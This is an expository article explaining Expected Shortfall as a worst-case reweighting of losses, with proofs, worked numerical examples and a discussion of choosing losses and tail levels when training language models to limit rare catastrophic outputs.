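# Expected Shortfall as worst-case reweighting, and its use in training language models against rare catastrophic outputs

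## Tail risk, Expected Shortfall and language-model training

Expected Shortfall (ES) is a risk measure equal to the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 0.01, for example, it is the average over the worst one percent. Banks and insurers use it to decide how much capital to hold against losses. More recently, machine-learning researchers have adopted it as a target for training language models. The usual target is an average over all outputs, and a very rare harm has little effect on that average even when the harm is very large.

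Very rare harms still happen every day when a chatbot is widely used. OpenAI (2025) reported that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. If one reply in a million does serious harm, that is about 2,500 harmful replies a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the same arithmetic to argue that developers need to measure events far out in the tail of a model's behaviour. Daily traffic has probably grown since July 2025. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, reports that OpenAI's products have more than one billion weekly users, up from over half a billion a year earlier. She also reports that people on individual plans send roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month.

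Suppose a catastrophic reply has a loss of 1000 and probability one in a million, an ordinary bad reply has a loss of 1 and probability 0.02, and every other reply has a loss of 0. The average loss is 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.021. Eliminating all 2,500 daily catastrophes would reduce it by only 0.001, to 0.020. In a test on ten thousand replies, chance variation in the number of ordinary bad replies shifts the measured average by more than 0.001.

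### Prompts, outputs, policies and losses

A prompt is the text that a language model receives, and an output is the text that it generates in reply. The model builds the output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and draws the next token from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by receiving scores for its own behaviour, and its practitioners call the rule for choosing the next step a policy. For a language model the policy π is the set of next-token probabilities, and the probability of a whole output y = (y₁, …, y_T) after a prompt x is their product:

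π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The same prompt can therefore lead to many different outputs. A model that has answered a question safely in every trial may still have a small probability of giving a dangerous answer.

The loss L is a number that scores how bad one output is, with larger values being worse. In practice the score often comes from a second model trained to grade text. L is random because users send different prompts and because the model draws different outputs for the same prompt. The base distribution P covers both sources of randomness, but papers differ in whether they let the prompt vary. Liu and colleagues fix one prompt and measure how often it leads to a harmful reply, whereas *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) draws prompts from a dataset. A quoted probability therefore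 depends on which prompts it covers. If one prompt in ten thousand is of a particular kind, a harmful reply can have a probability of one in a hundred on those prompts and still only one in a million over all traffic.

### Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall

Value at Risk (VaR) is the loss threshold that L exceeds with probability at most α. More exactly, VaR_α(L) is the smallest number ℓ for which P(L > ℓ) ≤ α. Take ten equally likely losses:

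0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 20

and set α = 0.25. Two of the ten losses are above 2, so L exceeds 2 with probability 0.2, which is within the allowance. Three are above 1, and 0.3 is too much. VaR is therefore 2.

This number would stay the same if the worst loss were 20,000 instead of 20. VaR marks where the tail begins and carries no information about how bad things get inside it. ES averages over the tail. The worst quarter of the probability consists of the case with loss 20 (probability 0.1), the case with loss 5 (another 0.1), and then 0.05 still to fill. The next case down has loss 2 and probability 0.1, so only half of it fits:

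ES = (0.1 · 20 + 0.1 · 5 + 0.05 · 2) / 0.25 = 2.6 / 0.25 = 10.4

The plain average of the ten losses is 2.9. With a worst loss of 20,000, ES would be 8,002.4.

Counting the third-worst case by half may look like bookkeeping, but the alternatives are worse. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR gives (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5, which is the average over the worst 20 percent of cases. Including the threshold case in full gives (20 + 5 + 2)/3 = 9, the average over the worst 30 percent. Neither is the quantity that α = 0.25 asks for. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, define ES with a correction term that brings in exactly the missing share of the threshold case. In terms of losses it reads:

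ES_α(L) = (1/α) · ( E[L · 1{L > VaR}] + VaR · (α − P(L > VaR)) )

Here E is the average under P, and 1{L > VaR} equals 1 when the loss is above VaR and 0 otherwise. If the losses above VaR have total probability exactly α, as they do for any continuous loss, the second term is zero and ES is the average of the losses above VaR.

The correction also keeps ES from jumping when α changes slightly. In the example, moving α from just under 0.3 to 0.3 drops VaR from 2 to 1, and the average of all losses at or above VaR drops from 9 to 5.8, while ES passes through 9 without a jump. Acerbi and Tasche prove that ES is continuous in α for every loss distribution with a finite average, and that it never falls as α shrinks. Both facts are useful for language models, where graders often give whole-number scores or a yes or no, so a large share of outputs can fall exactly at the threshold.

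### Where the measure came from

VaR became popular in the 1990s through RiskMetrics, a package of methods and data from the bank J.P. Morgan. *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall* (Herdegen and Munari, 2023) recounts that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, then adopted it for market risk. Critics soon pointed out that VaR can penalise diversification. Suppose each of two bonds loses 100 with probability 0.03, and the two never default together. At α = 0.05, each bond alone has a VaR of 0, because 0.03 is less than 0.05. A portfolio holding both loses 100 with probability 0.06, so its VaR is 100, which is more than the sum of the separate VaRs. The ES of each bond is 60 and the ES of the pair is 100, which is less than the sum of 120.

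*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and calls measures that have them "coherent". In terms of losses, a position that never loses money has no positive risk; multiplying all losses by a positive constant multiplies the risk by the same constant; adding a fixed amount to every loss adds that amount to the risk; and the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. VaR lacks the last property, as the bonds show. ES has it, so if a language model meets separate ES limits on two kinds of harm, say abusive language and leaked personal data, the sum of those limits is a limit on the ES of the combined loss, whereas the sum of separate VaR limits may not limit the VaR of the combined loss.

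A risk measure also has to be practical to optimise. In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) presented a technique that calculates VaR and minimises ES at the same time, so an investor doesn't need to know where the tail begins beforehand. In *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002) extended the technique to maximising expected return while keeping ES below a ceiling. They tested it on a portfolio of S&P 100 stocks and noted that setting several ceilings at different tail levels can shape the whole distribution of profits and losses. Training a language model for helpfulness under an ES limit on harm is a problem of the same form, with a policy in place of the portfolio.

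By then there were several definitions of the tail average. They agreed for continuous losses but differed for losses whose distributions have jumps, where some of them were not coherent. Acerbi and Tasche proved that ES with the correction term is coherent for any distribution, and that it is the quantity Rockafellar and Uryasev had been minimising. They also showed that the average of the worst αn (rounded down to a whole number) of n independent samples converges to ES as n grows, even in cases where the corresponding estimate of VaR does not converge.

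Herdegen and Munari report that ES has since replaced VaR as the reference measure for market risk in Basel III, the current international framework for banks, and that Switzerland uses it to set capital requirements for insurers. They also prove that ES equals the highest average loss that can result from reweighting the cases, if no case may become more than 1/α times as likely as before.

### Names and signs in the literature

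Because of this history, ES has several names. Most work on optimisation and machine learning calls it Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR). Herdegen and Munari also call it Average Value at Risk, which describes their starting formula, where ES at level α is the average of VaR_β over all levels β between 0 and α. In the ten-loss example, VaR_β is 20 for β below 0.1, then 5 up to 0.2, then 2, and averaging those values up to 0.25 gives 10.4 again. Rockafellar and Uryasev also list mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR as synonyms. Some papers have used "expected shortfall" for other quantities, so it is safer to check a paper's formula than to rely on the name.

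The word "conditional" in CVaR can mislead. Many papers define CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at or beyond VaR, but when losses tie at the threshold, this gives a different number from Expected Shortfall (9 instead of 10.4 in the example). Chaudhary and colleagues use this conditional definition, which is harmless as long as their reward scores are effectively continuous.

Sign conventions also vary. Acerbi and Tasche, like Herdegen and Munari, work with a profit X, so bad outcomes are low values, and they put a minus sign in front of the tail average to make ES positive for a risky position. Papers on reinforcement learning usually work with a reward R, average its lowest fraction α, and leave out the minus sign, so their CVaR is to be maximised. If L = −R, the ES of the loss L is minus the CVaR of the reward R. Some authors also write the confidence level 1 − α where others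 write α, so the worst one percent may appear as 0.01 or as 0.99. Acerbi and Tasche had to make this swap when they quoted an earlier definition of CVaR.

### Learning from human feedback, and limits on cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a model that merely continues text into one that behaves as people want. Chaudhary and colleagues describe it in three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on examples of good behaviour. Next, the model produces two outputs y₁ and y₂ for the same prompt x, human annotators mark which one they prefer, and the developers fit a reward model r to many such choices. The usual assumption is that the annotators prefer y₁ with probability e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)), so equal rewards mean even odds and a lead of 2 means about 88 percent. In the third step the model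 generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The quantity it maximises is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the model after the first step, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy's probabilities have drifted from it, and β sets the price of drifting. The drift penalty discourages the policy from chasing quirks of the reward model into strange text. The first term is a plain average over prompts and outputs, so an output with probability one in a million counts with a weight of one in a million.

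Constraining a cost means giving the training process a second number with a ceiling on it: maximise the reward, provided that the average loss E[L] stays at or below some limit d. A common method attaches a price λ to the loss and trains on the reward minus λ times the loss. The algorithm raises λ while the measured loss is above d and lowers it while there is room to spare, until the limit roughly holds. Chaudhary and colleagues point to earlier work by Dai and colleagues that puts such a limit on the expected harmfulness of outputs, and they object that good scores on some outputs can make up for bad scores on others. The three-level example from the start shows how much room this leaves. Halve the ordinary bad replies, from probability 0.02 to 0.01, and make catastrophes eleven times as frequent. The average loss is 0.01 + 0.011 = 0.021, exactly as before, so any ceiling that admitted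 the first model admits the second, although the daily number of catastrophes has gone from 2,500 to 27,500. An ES constraint puts the ceiling on the tail instead:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), provided that ES_α(L) ≤ d

At α = 0.01, the first model has an ES of about 1.1 and the second about 2.1, so a ceiling of 1.5 accepts the first model and rejects the second. This assumes the developer knows the true probabilities. A developer who has only samples may never have seen a catastrophe from either model.

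## Why Expected Shortfall equals a worst-case reweighting

An upper bound on ES is also an upper bound on the average loss under many distributions. If a model's loss has an ES of at most 1.5 at α = 0.01, its average loss is at most 1.5 under P and under any distribution that makes no case more than 100 times as likely as P does. This follows from a theorem called the dual representation of Expected Shortfall. For finitely many losses, the proof takes little more than sorting and adding.

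To reweight P is to multiply the probability of each case by a factor w, called the density of the new distribution Q with respect to P. The factors cannot be negative, and their average under P must be 1 so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The average loss under Q is then E_Q[L] = E[w · L]. A tail reweighting is a Q whose density never exceeds 1/α. The theorem is:

ES_α(L) = sup E_Q[L], taken over all Q with density at most 1/α

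The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that none of these averages exceeds. The average under one of the distributions, the worst-case reweighting Q*, equals this number, so the supremum here is the largest average.

### The proof for finitely many losses

The reweighting can be described as the choice of an adversary who has one unit of probability to distribute and wants the average loss to be as high as possible. A case with probability p under P can receive at most p/α. Moving weight from a milder case to a worse one always raises the average, so the adversary gives the worst case its full p/α, then the next worst, and so on until the unit runs out. The last case may get only part of its allowance. Counting that case in part, the cases that receive weight have a total P-probability of exactly α. Their weighted average loss is therefore the average loss in the worst fraction α, which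 is ES.

To confirm that no other reweighting does better, Herdegen and Munari measure every loss from the threshold. Let the possible losses be ℓ_1 > ℓ_2 > … > ℓ_N, with probabilities p_1, …, p_N under P and q_1, …, q_N under Q. Let K be the first position at which the running total p_1 + … + p_K reaches α. Then

ES_α(L) = ℓ_K + Σ_{k<K} (ℓ_k − ℓ_K) · p_k/α

E_Q[L] = ℓ_K + Σ_{k<K} (ℓ_k − ℓ_K) · q_k − Σ_{k>K} (ℓ_K − ℓ_k) · q_k

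The cap means that q_k ≤ p_k/α, so the sum over the worst losses is never larger in the second formula than in the first. The second formula also subtracts a sum that cannot be negative. Hence E_Q[L] ≤ ES_α(L) for every tail reweighting. The adversary's own choice has q_k = p_k/α for every loss above ℓ_K and gives no weight to losses below it, so in that case the two formulas agree. (Herdegen and Munari use the formulas to compare only the signs of the two sides, and then add a constant to the loss to cover all other values.)

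In the earlier example, the ten equally likely losses are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 20, and α = 0.25. The density is capped at 4, so no case can go from probability 0.1 to more than 0.4. The adversary gives 0.4 to the loss of 20 and 0.4 to the loss of 5. The remaining 0.2 goes to the loss of 2, which gives it a density of 2, and the other seven losses get nothing. The average is 0.4 · 20 + 0.4 · 5 + 0.2 · 2 = 10.4, the same as the ES. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) gives this as a practical procedure for m training examples, which sorts them by loss and assigns 1/(αm) to each, starting with the largest, until the total reaches 1.

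In general, Q* has density 1/α on losses above VaR and 0 on losses below it. If some cases fall exactly at VaR, they share what is left. Embrechts and Wang (2015), in *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall*, derive the size of that share, which in terms of α gives those cases a density of

(α − P(L > VaR)) / (α · P(L = VaR))

In the ten-loss example this is 0.05 / (0.25 · 0.1) = 2, as before.

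At α = 0.01, the model with catastrophic replies (loss 1000, probability one in a million) and ordinary bad replies (loss 1, probability 0.02) has a VaR of 1. Q* multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by 100, to one in ten thousand. The remaining 0.9999 of the probability goes to ordinary bad replies, whose density is just under 50, and harmless replies get none. The average loss under Q* is 0.1 + 0.9999, or about 1.1. Q* is not always unique. Here the ordinary bad replies all have the same loss, so the adversary could instead give about half of them density 100 and the rest density 0 without changing the average.

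### Losses with infinitely many values

Two more steps extend the theorem to other losses. Herdegen and Munari approximate a bounded loss by one with finitely many values. For instance, rounding every loss up to the next multiple of a small number ε raises both sides of the theorem by at most ε, which can be arbitrarily small. Most automated graders score text within a fixed range, so this step completes the proof for them.

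For unbounded losses, Herdegen and Munari cut off the extreme values and then move the cut-offs outwards. The cap on the density is essential to this step. If L′ is the loss after the cut, then for every tail reweighting

E_Q[|L − L′|] ≤ E[|L − L′|] / α

The right-hand side doesn't depend on Q, and it shrinks to zero if L has a finite average under P. The same cut-offs therefore work against every adversary. The theorem requires only that the loss have a finite average, with no assumption about ties or the shape of the distribution. Herdegen and Munari trace the first complete proof, for bounded losses, to a 2002 textbook by Föllmer and Schied.

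### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

A search over all tail reweightings would be awkward to run on a computer. The formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced in 2000 replaces it with a search over a single number t:

ES_α(L) = min over t of ( t + E[(L − t)₊] / α )

Here (L − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or 0 if it doesn't. Ang, Sun and Yao (2018), in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, connect the formula to the reweighting set with a short chain of inequalities. For any number t and any tail reweighting Q,

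E_Q[L] = t + E_Q[L − t] ≤ t + E_Q[(L − t)₊] ≤ t + E[(L − t)₊] / α

The first inequality replaces negative values of L − t with 0, and the second uses the cap on the density. Since the chain holds for every Q, it holds for the largest average, so ES is at most the expression on the right for every t. When t is VaR and Q = Q*, both inequalities become equalities. The first does because Q* gives no weight to losses below t, so replacing negative values with 0 doesn't change the average. The second does because losses above t have the full density 1/α and losses equal to t contribute 0 on both sides. The minimum of the right-hand expression over t is therefore exactly ES.

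In the ten-loss example the excesses over t = 2 are 18 and 3, so E[(L − 2)₊] = 2.1 and the expression is 2 + 2.1/0.25 = 10.4. Other values of t give more:

| t | E[(L − t)₊] | t + E[(L − t)₊] / 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 11.0 |

Embrechts and Wang use the slope of the expression to prove that VaR is the minimiser. Raising t by a small amount δ adds δ to the first term and subtracts δ · P(L > t)/α from the second. The expression therefore falls while P(L > t) is greater than α and rises once it is less than α, so the minimum is at VaR. If P(L > t) equals α over a whole interval, the expression is flat there and any t in the interval is a minimiser. Minimising the formula therefore finds VaR and ES together.

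The formula is convenient for training a model because, at a fixed t, it is an ordinary average over cases drawn from P, so the trainer doesn't have to construct Q* or sample from it. As long as the average is taken under the true P, a badly chosen t can make the result too high but never too low. Finding one t for which the expression is at most d is therefore enough to show that ES is at most d.

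### What a ceiling on ES guarantees

ES_α(L) ≤ d exactly when the average loss is at most d under every tail reweighting. For example, suppose a developer measures ES at α = 0.01 on last month's prompts, and next month the mix of prompts changes but the model stays the same. If no prompt becomes more than 100 times as frequent, and every prompt that could appear next month could also have appeared last month, then next month's average loss is at most last month's ES, whichever prompts become more common.

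The theorem also bounds the average loss on subgroups. Suppose prompts in Welsh are 3 percent of traffic. Restricting P to those prompts gives each of them a density of 1/0.03, or about 33, and everything else a density of 0. Since 33 is below the cap of 100, the restricted distribution is a tail reweighting, so the average loss on Welsh prompts is at most the ES. The same bound holds for any group that makes up at least a fraction α of cases, even if nobody has identified the group.

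*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) defines a subgroup of P as any distribution Q that satisfies P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ α and some distribution Q′. These subgroups are exactly the tail reweightings. If Q is a subgroup, then aQ never exceeds P, so the density of Q relative to P is at most 1/a, which is at most 1/α. Conversely, if that density is at most 1/α, then (P − αQ)/(1 − α) has no negative probabilities and can serve as Q′ with a = α.

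Li and colleagues value this definition because badly served groups are hard to name in advance. They give the example of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The model's errors vary significantly between groups when age and race are considered together rather than separately, so an evaluator who checks one attribute at a time can miss a badly served group. Li and colleagues apply the bound to the average loss at each value of chosen attributes, rather than to each individual loss. Averaging reduces the random variation in individual losses, which makes the test less severe.

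An evaluator can also use the guarantee in reverse, by fixing the highest acceptable average loss and finding the smallest α at which ES stays within it. Every subgroup of at least that size then has an average loss within the limit. For the ten losses and a limit of 9, the smallest such α is 0.3, since ES is exactly 9 at α = 0.3 and higher for smaller α. A model that satisfies the limit only for large α may be failing a sizeable minority.

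*DORO* (2021) considers a training set that contains several groups but no group labels. Without these labels, a trainer can't calculate the worst group's average loss. However, ES is an upper bound on that loss as long as α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, so minimising ES lowers the bound.

The ceiling can be far above any real group's loss. In the catastrophe example, Q* consists entirely of replies that went wrong, drawn from across all traffic, but no language community or type of user gets only bad replies. If failures were spread evenly, every group would have an average loss of 0.021, about a fiftieth of the ES. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, acknowledge that training against this kind of worst case is more conservative than using methods that are given the groups. In their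 experiments, it often improved results on hard cases but moderately reduced average performance.

The worst average over groups of whole cases can be slightly lower than the worst average over all reweightings. Among the ten losses, a group of at least a quarter must contain three cases or more, so its average loss is at most 9, while ES is 10.4. Artzner and colleagues had defined a risk measure of this kind as the worst average over events with probability above α. Acerbi and Tasche showed that this measure can change with how the cases are divided up, even when the distribution of losses stays the same. Embrechts and Wang note that the difference disappears once cases can be split, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether the case with loss 2 belongs to the group.

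The guarantee does not cover groups with a share below α. Suppose all the catastrophes come from one in every ten thousand prompts, and one reply in a hundred to those prompts is catastrophic. The average loss on those prompts is at least 0.01 · 1000 = 10, about nine times the ES of 1.1. If losses are never negative, a group with a share g below α still has an average loss of at most (α/g) · ES. Here that bound is 100 · 1.1 = 110, which is of little practical use.

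### Adding, averaging and mixing

The theorem makes subadditivity, the property that the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks, almost immediate. Under any single Q, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

E_Q[L₁ + L₂] = E_Q[L₁] + E_Q[L₂] ≤ ES_α(L₁) + ES_α(L₂)

This holds for every tail reweighting, including the one that is worst for L₁ + L₂, so ES_α(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ES_α(L₁) + ES_α(L₂). Multiplying a loss by a positive constant multiplies every E_Q[L] by the same constant. Combining the two facts shows that ES is convex, meaning that for any λ between 0 and 1

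ES_α(λL₁ + (1 − λ)L₂) ≤ λ ES_α(L₁) + (1 − λ) ES_α(L₂)

Embrechts and Wang compare seven proofs of subadditivity and call this one probably the most mathematically advanced. Most of the difficulty is in proving the theorem, for which they use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to test one hypothesis against another. Herdegen and Munari give an elementary proof that doesn't need the lemma.

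The two bonds from the discussion of VaR show why the inequality can be strict. At α = 0.05 the cap is 20, so an adversary who attacks one bond can raise its default probability from 0.03 to 0.6. Each bond loses 100 if it defaults, which makes its ES 60. An adversary who attacks both bonds must choose a single Q. Because the two defaults never happen together, giving each a probability of 0.6 would require a total of 1.2. The total cannot exceed 1, so the ES of the pair is 100, less than the 120 from adding the two separate ES values.

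VaR is not subadditive, as the same bonds showed. The largest average over any fixed set of distributions is always subadditive, so VaR cannot be expressed that way and has no counterpart to the subgroup guarantee. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* points out that textbooks often illustrate VaR with Gaussian losses, a special case in which it is subadditive, and so lead readers to think that it always is.

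ES is convex when two losses are averaged case by case while P stays the same. Training a language model changes P, because the policy sets the probabilities of the outputs. As a function of those probabilities, ES is concave, because the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression is linear in P at each t and a minimum of linear functions is concave. Mixing two models that each meet a limit on ES can therefore produce a model that exceeds it. Suppose model A always has a loss of 1, and model B has a loss of 2 with probability 0.005 and otherwise 0. At α = 0.01, both have an ES of 1. If a developer sends each prompt to A or B at random with equal probability, the worst one percent consists of a quarter at loss 2 and three quarters at loss 1, and ES rises to 1.25.

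### The amplification cap and the support limit

Tail reweightings have two limits that matter most for catastrophic outputs. The first is that no event can become more than 1/α times as likely, so Q(A) ≤ P(A)/α for every event A. At α = 0.01, the adversary can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe to at most one in ten thousand. If the catastrophe has a loss of 1000, it contributes about 0.1 of an ES of 1.1, and ordinary bad replies contribute the rest. A smaller α raises this cap. When α = 1, only Q = P is allowed, and ES is the average loss under P. As α approaches 0, ES approaches the highest loss that has any probability under P.

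Attackers can easily exceed the cap. Someone who sends only a prompt that normally makes up one in a billion messages raises its frequency a billionfold, so an ES ceiling at α = 0.01 puts no useful limit on the average loss in that person's conversations.

A common alternative requires the KL divergence of Q from P, which is the average of ln w under Q, to be at most ln(1/α). (This KL divergence compares an adversary's distribution with P, unlike the KL penalty in learning from human feedback, which compares a policy with an earlier policy.) If w is at most 1/α everywhere, the average of ln w is at most ln(1/α), so the KL set contains every tail reweighting. The worst-case average over this set is called the entropic value-at-risk, which *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2020) describes as an upper bound on both VaR and CVaR.

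The KL set doesn't cap the reweighting of individual events, so its worst-case average loss can be much larger than ES. At α = 0.01, the adversary can use the whole KL budget to raise the probability of the one-in-a-million catastrophe to about 0.38. The worst-case average loss is then about 380, compared with an ES of 1.1. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) gives the worst-case distribution, whose density grows exponentially with the loss.

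Duchi and Namkoong point out that the KL worst case is so sensitive to extreme losses that it is finite only if the average of e^(sL) is finite for some s > 0, a much stronger condition than a finite average loss. They also study a family of sets, indexed by k, that runs from the KL set (k = 1) to the capped set of ES (k = ∞). For k between these extremes, they prove that the guaranteed error of a model trained on n samples shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2) when k is at least 2, but only like n^(−1/11) when k = 1.1.

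The other limit is that an event with probability zero under P has probability zero under every tail reweighting, because any factor times zero is zero. A language model normally gives every possible output a nonzero probability, but a test that draws prompts from a fixed list gives probability zero to every prompt that isn't on the list. The test's ES is therefore the same whether the model answers those prompts well or disastrously. Replacing P with a finite sample of outputs likewise gives probability zero to every output missing from the sample.

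A KL set also excludes any Q that gives weight to an outcome P rules out, because the KL divergence is then infinite. Ganguly and Křetínský demonstrated this by adding a disaster with probability zero under P and raising its loss from 50 to 1000. The entropic value-at-risk, which is the worst case over a KL set, did not change. The worst case over distributions within a fixed distance of P rose by 807.5 when the distance depended on how far probability had to move between outcomes.

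## Choosing the loss, the tail level and what gets reweighted

Before training, a developer must decide how to score harm, what fraction of outcomes to include in the worst-case average, and whether the adversary may reweight prompts, outputs or both. A poor choice on any of these can leave ES barely affected by catastrophic outputs, so that a ceiling on ES does little to prevent them.

### Yes/no losses

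Many safety tests record only whether an output is harmful. The loss is then 1 with some probability p and 0 otherwise, and

ES_α(L) = min(p/α, 1)

The cap on reweighting lets an adversary raise the probability of harm from p to p/α, or to 1 if p/α is more than 1. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Boosted CVaR Classification* for classifiers that incur a loss of 1 for each wrong answer. They conclude that, among classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input, the one with the lowest average error also has the lowest ES, so training on ES cannot improve on ordinary training.

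For any ceiling d below 1, ES ≤ d is equivalent to p ≤ αd. At α = 0.01, a ceiling of 0.5 requires that at most one output in 200 be harmful, which the developer could have stated directly. Once p exceeds α, ES stays at 1, so at α = 0.01 it doesn't change when a model goes from 50 percent harmful outputs to 2 percent.

Graders often give more detail than a yes or no, and evaluators then discard it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model that scores outputs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counts an output as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. This cutoff suits the paper's aim of estimating a probability, but it would waste information in an ES constraint. Suppose one output in a thousand scores 1 and another 2 percent score 0.5. With the cutoff, p is 0.001 and ES at α = 0.01 is 0.1. With the original scores, a tenth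 of the worst one percent has a loss of 1 and the rest has a loss of 0.5, so ES is 0.55. Only the ES from the original scores can reflect an improvement in the milder outputs.

### Graded losses and capped scores

With graded losses, ES depends on the sizes of the losses as well as their order. In the running example, the loss of 1000 means that one catastrophe is as bad as a thousand ordinary bad replies, and someone has to defend that ratio. Automatic scores rarely support such ratios. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the example of a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85, which could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research. They also point out that rewards learned from human comparisons capture only an ordering. Their method treats human ratings as the true loss and uses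 automatic scores only to filter candidate outputs.

Learned rewards also may not be comparable across prompts. The usual formula for predicting annotators' choices depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so subtracting 5 from the reward of every reply to a cooking question leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The lowest one percent of rewards over all traffic may then consist largely of harmless recipes. A loss that ranks outputs to different prompts therefore needs a scorer calibrated across prompts.

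Most automatic scores also have a maximum, usually 1, and all outcomes too severe for the scale get that same score. If the scale in the running example stopped at 10, a catastrophe would count as ten ordinary bad replies, and its contribution to ES at α = 0.01 would fall from 0.1 to 0.001. If the scale stopped at 1, catastrophes and ordinary bad replies would both score 1, so the loss would be a yes/no loss with p = 0.020001. ES would then be exactly 1, and would stay at 1 even if training eliminated every catastrophe.

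Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, ran into this ceiling when they tested eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models rated each response for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. From the four ratings h₁ to h₄, each between 0 and 1, they calculated a combined harm score:

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

Averaged over the worst 5 percent of prompts, H was between 0.96 and 0.998 for ten of the eleven models and 0.77 for the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Abhishek and colleagues therefore prefer to sum −ln(1 − h) over the four ratings, which rises steeply as a rating approaches 1. They add a tiny constant inside the logarithm to keep it finite. On this scale the same ten models range from 3.5 to 8.4. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B, for example, score 0.995 and 0.998 on the capped scale but 6.0 and 8.4 on the logarithmic one.

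The logarithm stretches the top of the scale without adding information about severity. If every judge gives two responses the maximum rating, the responses get the same score with or without the logarithm, however different their consequences. Abhishek and colleagues treat their scores as a ranking, not as estimates of real-world harm. To measure catastrophes, a developer needs a grader that can distinguish them from the worst ordinary harms and a scale that extends far enough to record the difference.

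Capping the loss does make estimation easier. Chen and colleagues assume bounded ratings in the theorem behind their method, although they say a more involved proof could relax this. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) prove an error bound for one form of ES. The bound is proportional to M/α, where M is the highest possible loss, so raising M from 1 to 1000 makes it a thousand times wider.

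The developer must also decide what the loss should leave out. Chen and colleagues give refusals a rating of 0, and note that a model can then meet any limit by refusing everything. The reward must therefore penalize needless refusals. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) keeps harm in a separate cost model, as Dai and colleagues did when limiting expected harm. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead applies ES to the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model. If that reward also measures helpfulness, the worst one percent may contain many harmless replies that are dull or oddly worded.

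### The tail level

At α = 0.01, catastrophes contribute only 0.1 of the running example's ES of 1.0999, because of the cap on reweighting. Their contribution grows as α shrinks. For any α between one in a million and 0.020001, the total probability of a bad reply,

ES_α(L) = 1 + 0.000999/α

| Tail level α | ES | Part due to catastrophes | Share of ES | Tail samples per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
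| 1 (plain average) | 0.021 | 0.001 | 5% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0999 | 0.1 | 9% | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.999 | 1 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10.99 | 10 | 91% | 100 |
| 0.00001 | 100.9 | 100 | 99% | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 1000 | 1000 | 100% | 1 |

At α = 0.01, ordinary harms make up so much of the tail that a developer can meet a ceiling on ES without preventing any catastrophes. Suppose the ceiling is 1. Eliminating every catastrophe would bring ES down to 1, but so would cutting the rate of ordinary bad replies from 0.02 to 0.009, since (0.001 + 0.009)/0.01 = 1. The second option would leave all 2,500 daily catastrophes in place, and it is much easier because ordinary bad replies turn up in almost any large batch of samples.

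If a catastrophe has probability p and is s times as bad as the ordinary harms that fill the rest of the tail, α must be below about p · s for catastrophes to account for more than half of ES. For a one-in-a-million catastrophe that is 1000 times as bad, this threshold is α ≈ 0.001. At α = one in a million, the tail contains only catastrophes and ES is 1000, but a million samples then supply only one loss to average, and they may not include a catastrophe. A tail level large enough to estimate from ordinary samples is usually large enough for ordinary harms to outweigh catastrophes in the average. Setting α by the p · s rule also requires at least a rough estimate of p, which is often what the developer is trying to find out.

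A tail level can also be too large to have any effect. When α exceeds 0.020001, the worst fraction α includes every bad reply and some harmless ones, so ES is the average loss divided by α, or 0.021/α. Limiting ES is then equivalent to limiting the average loss.

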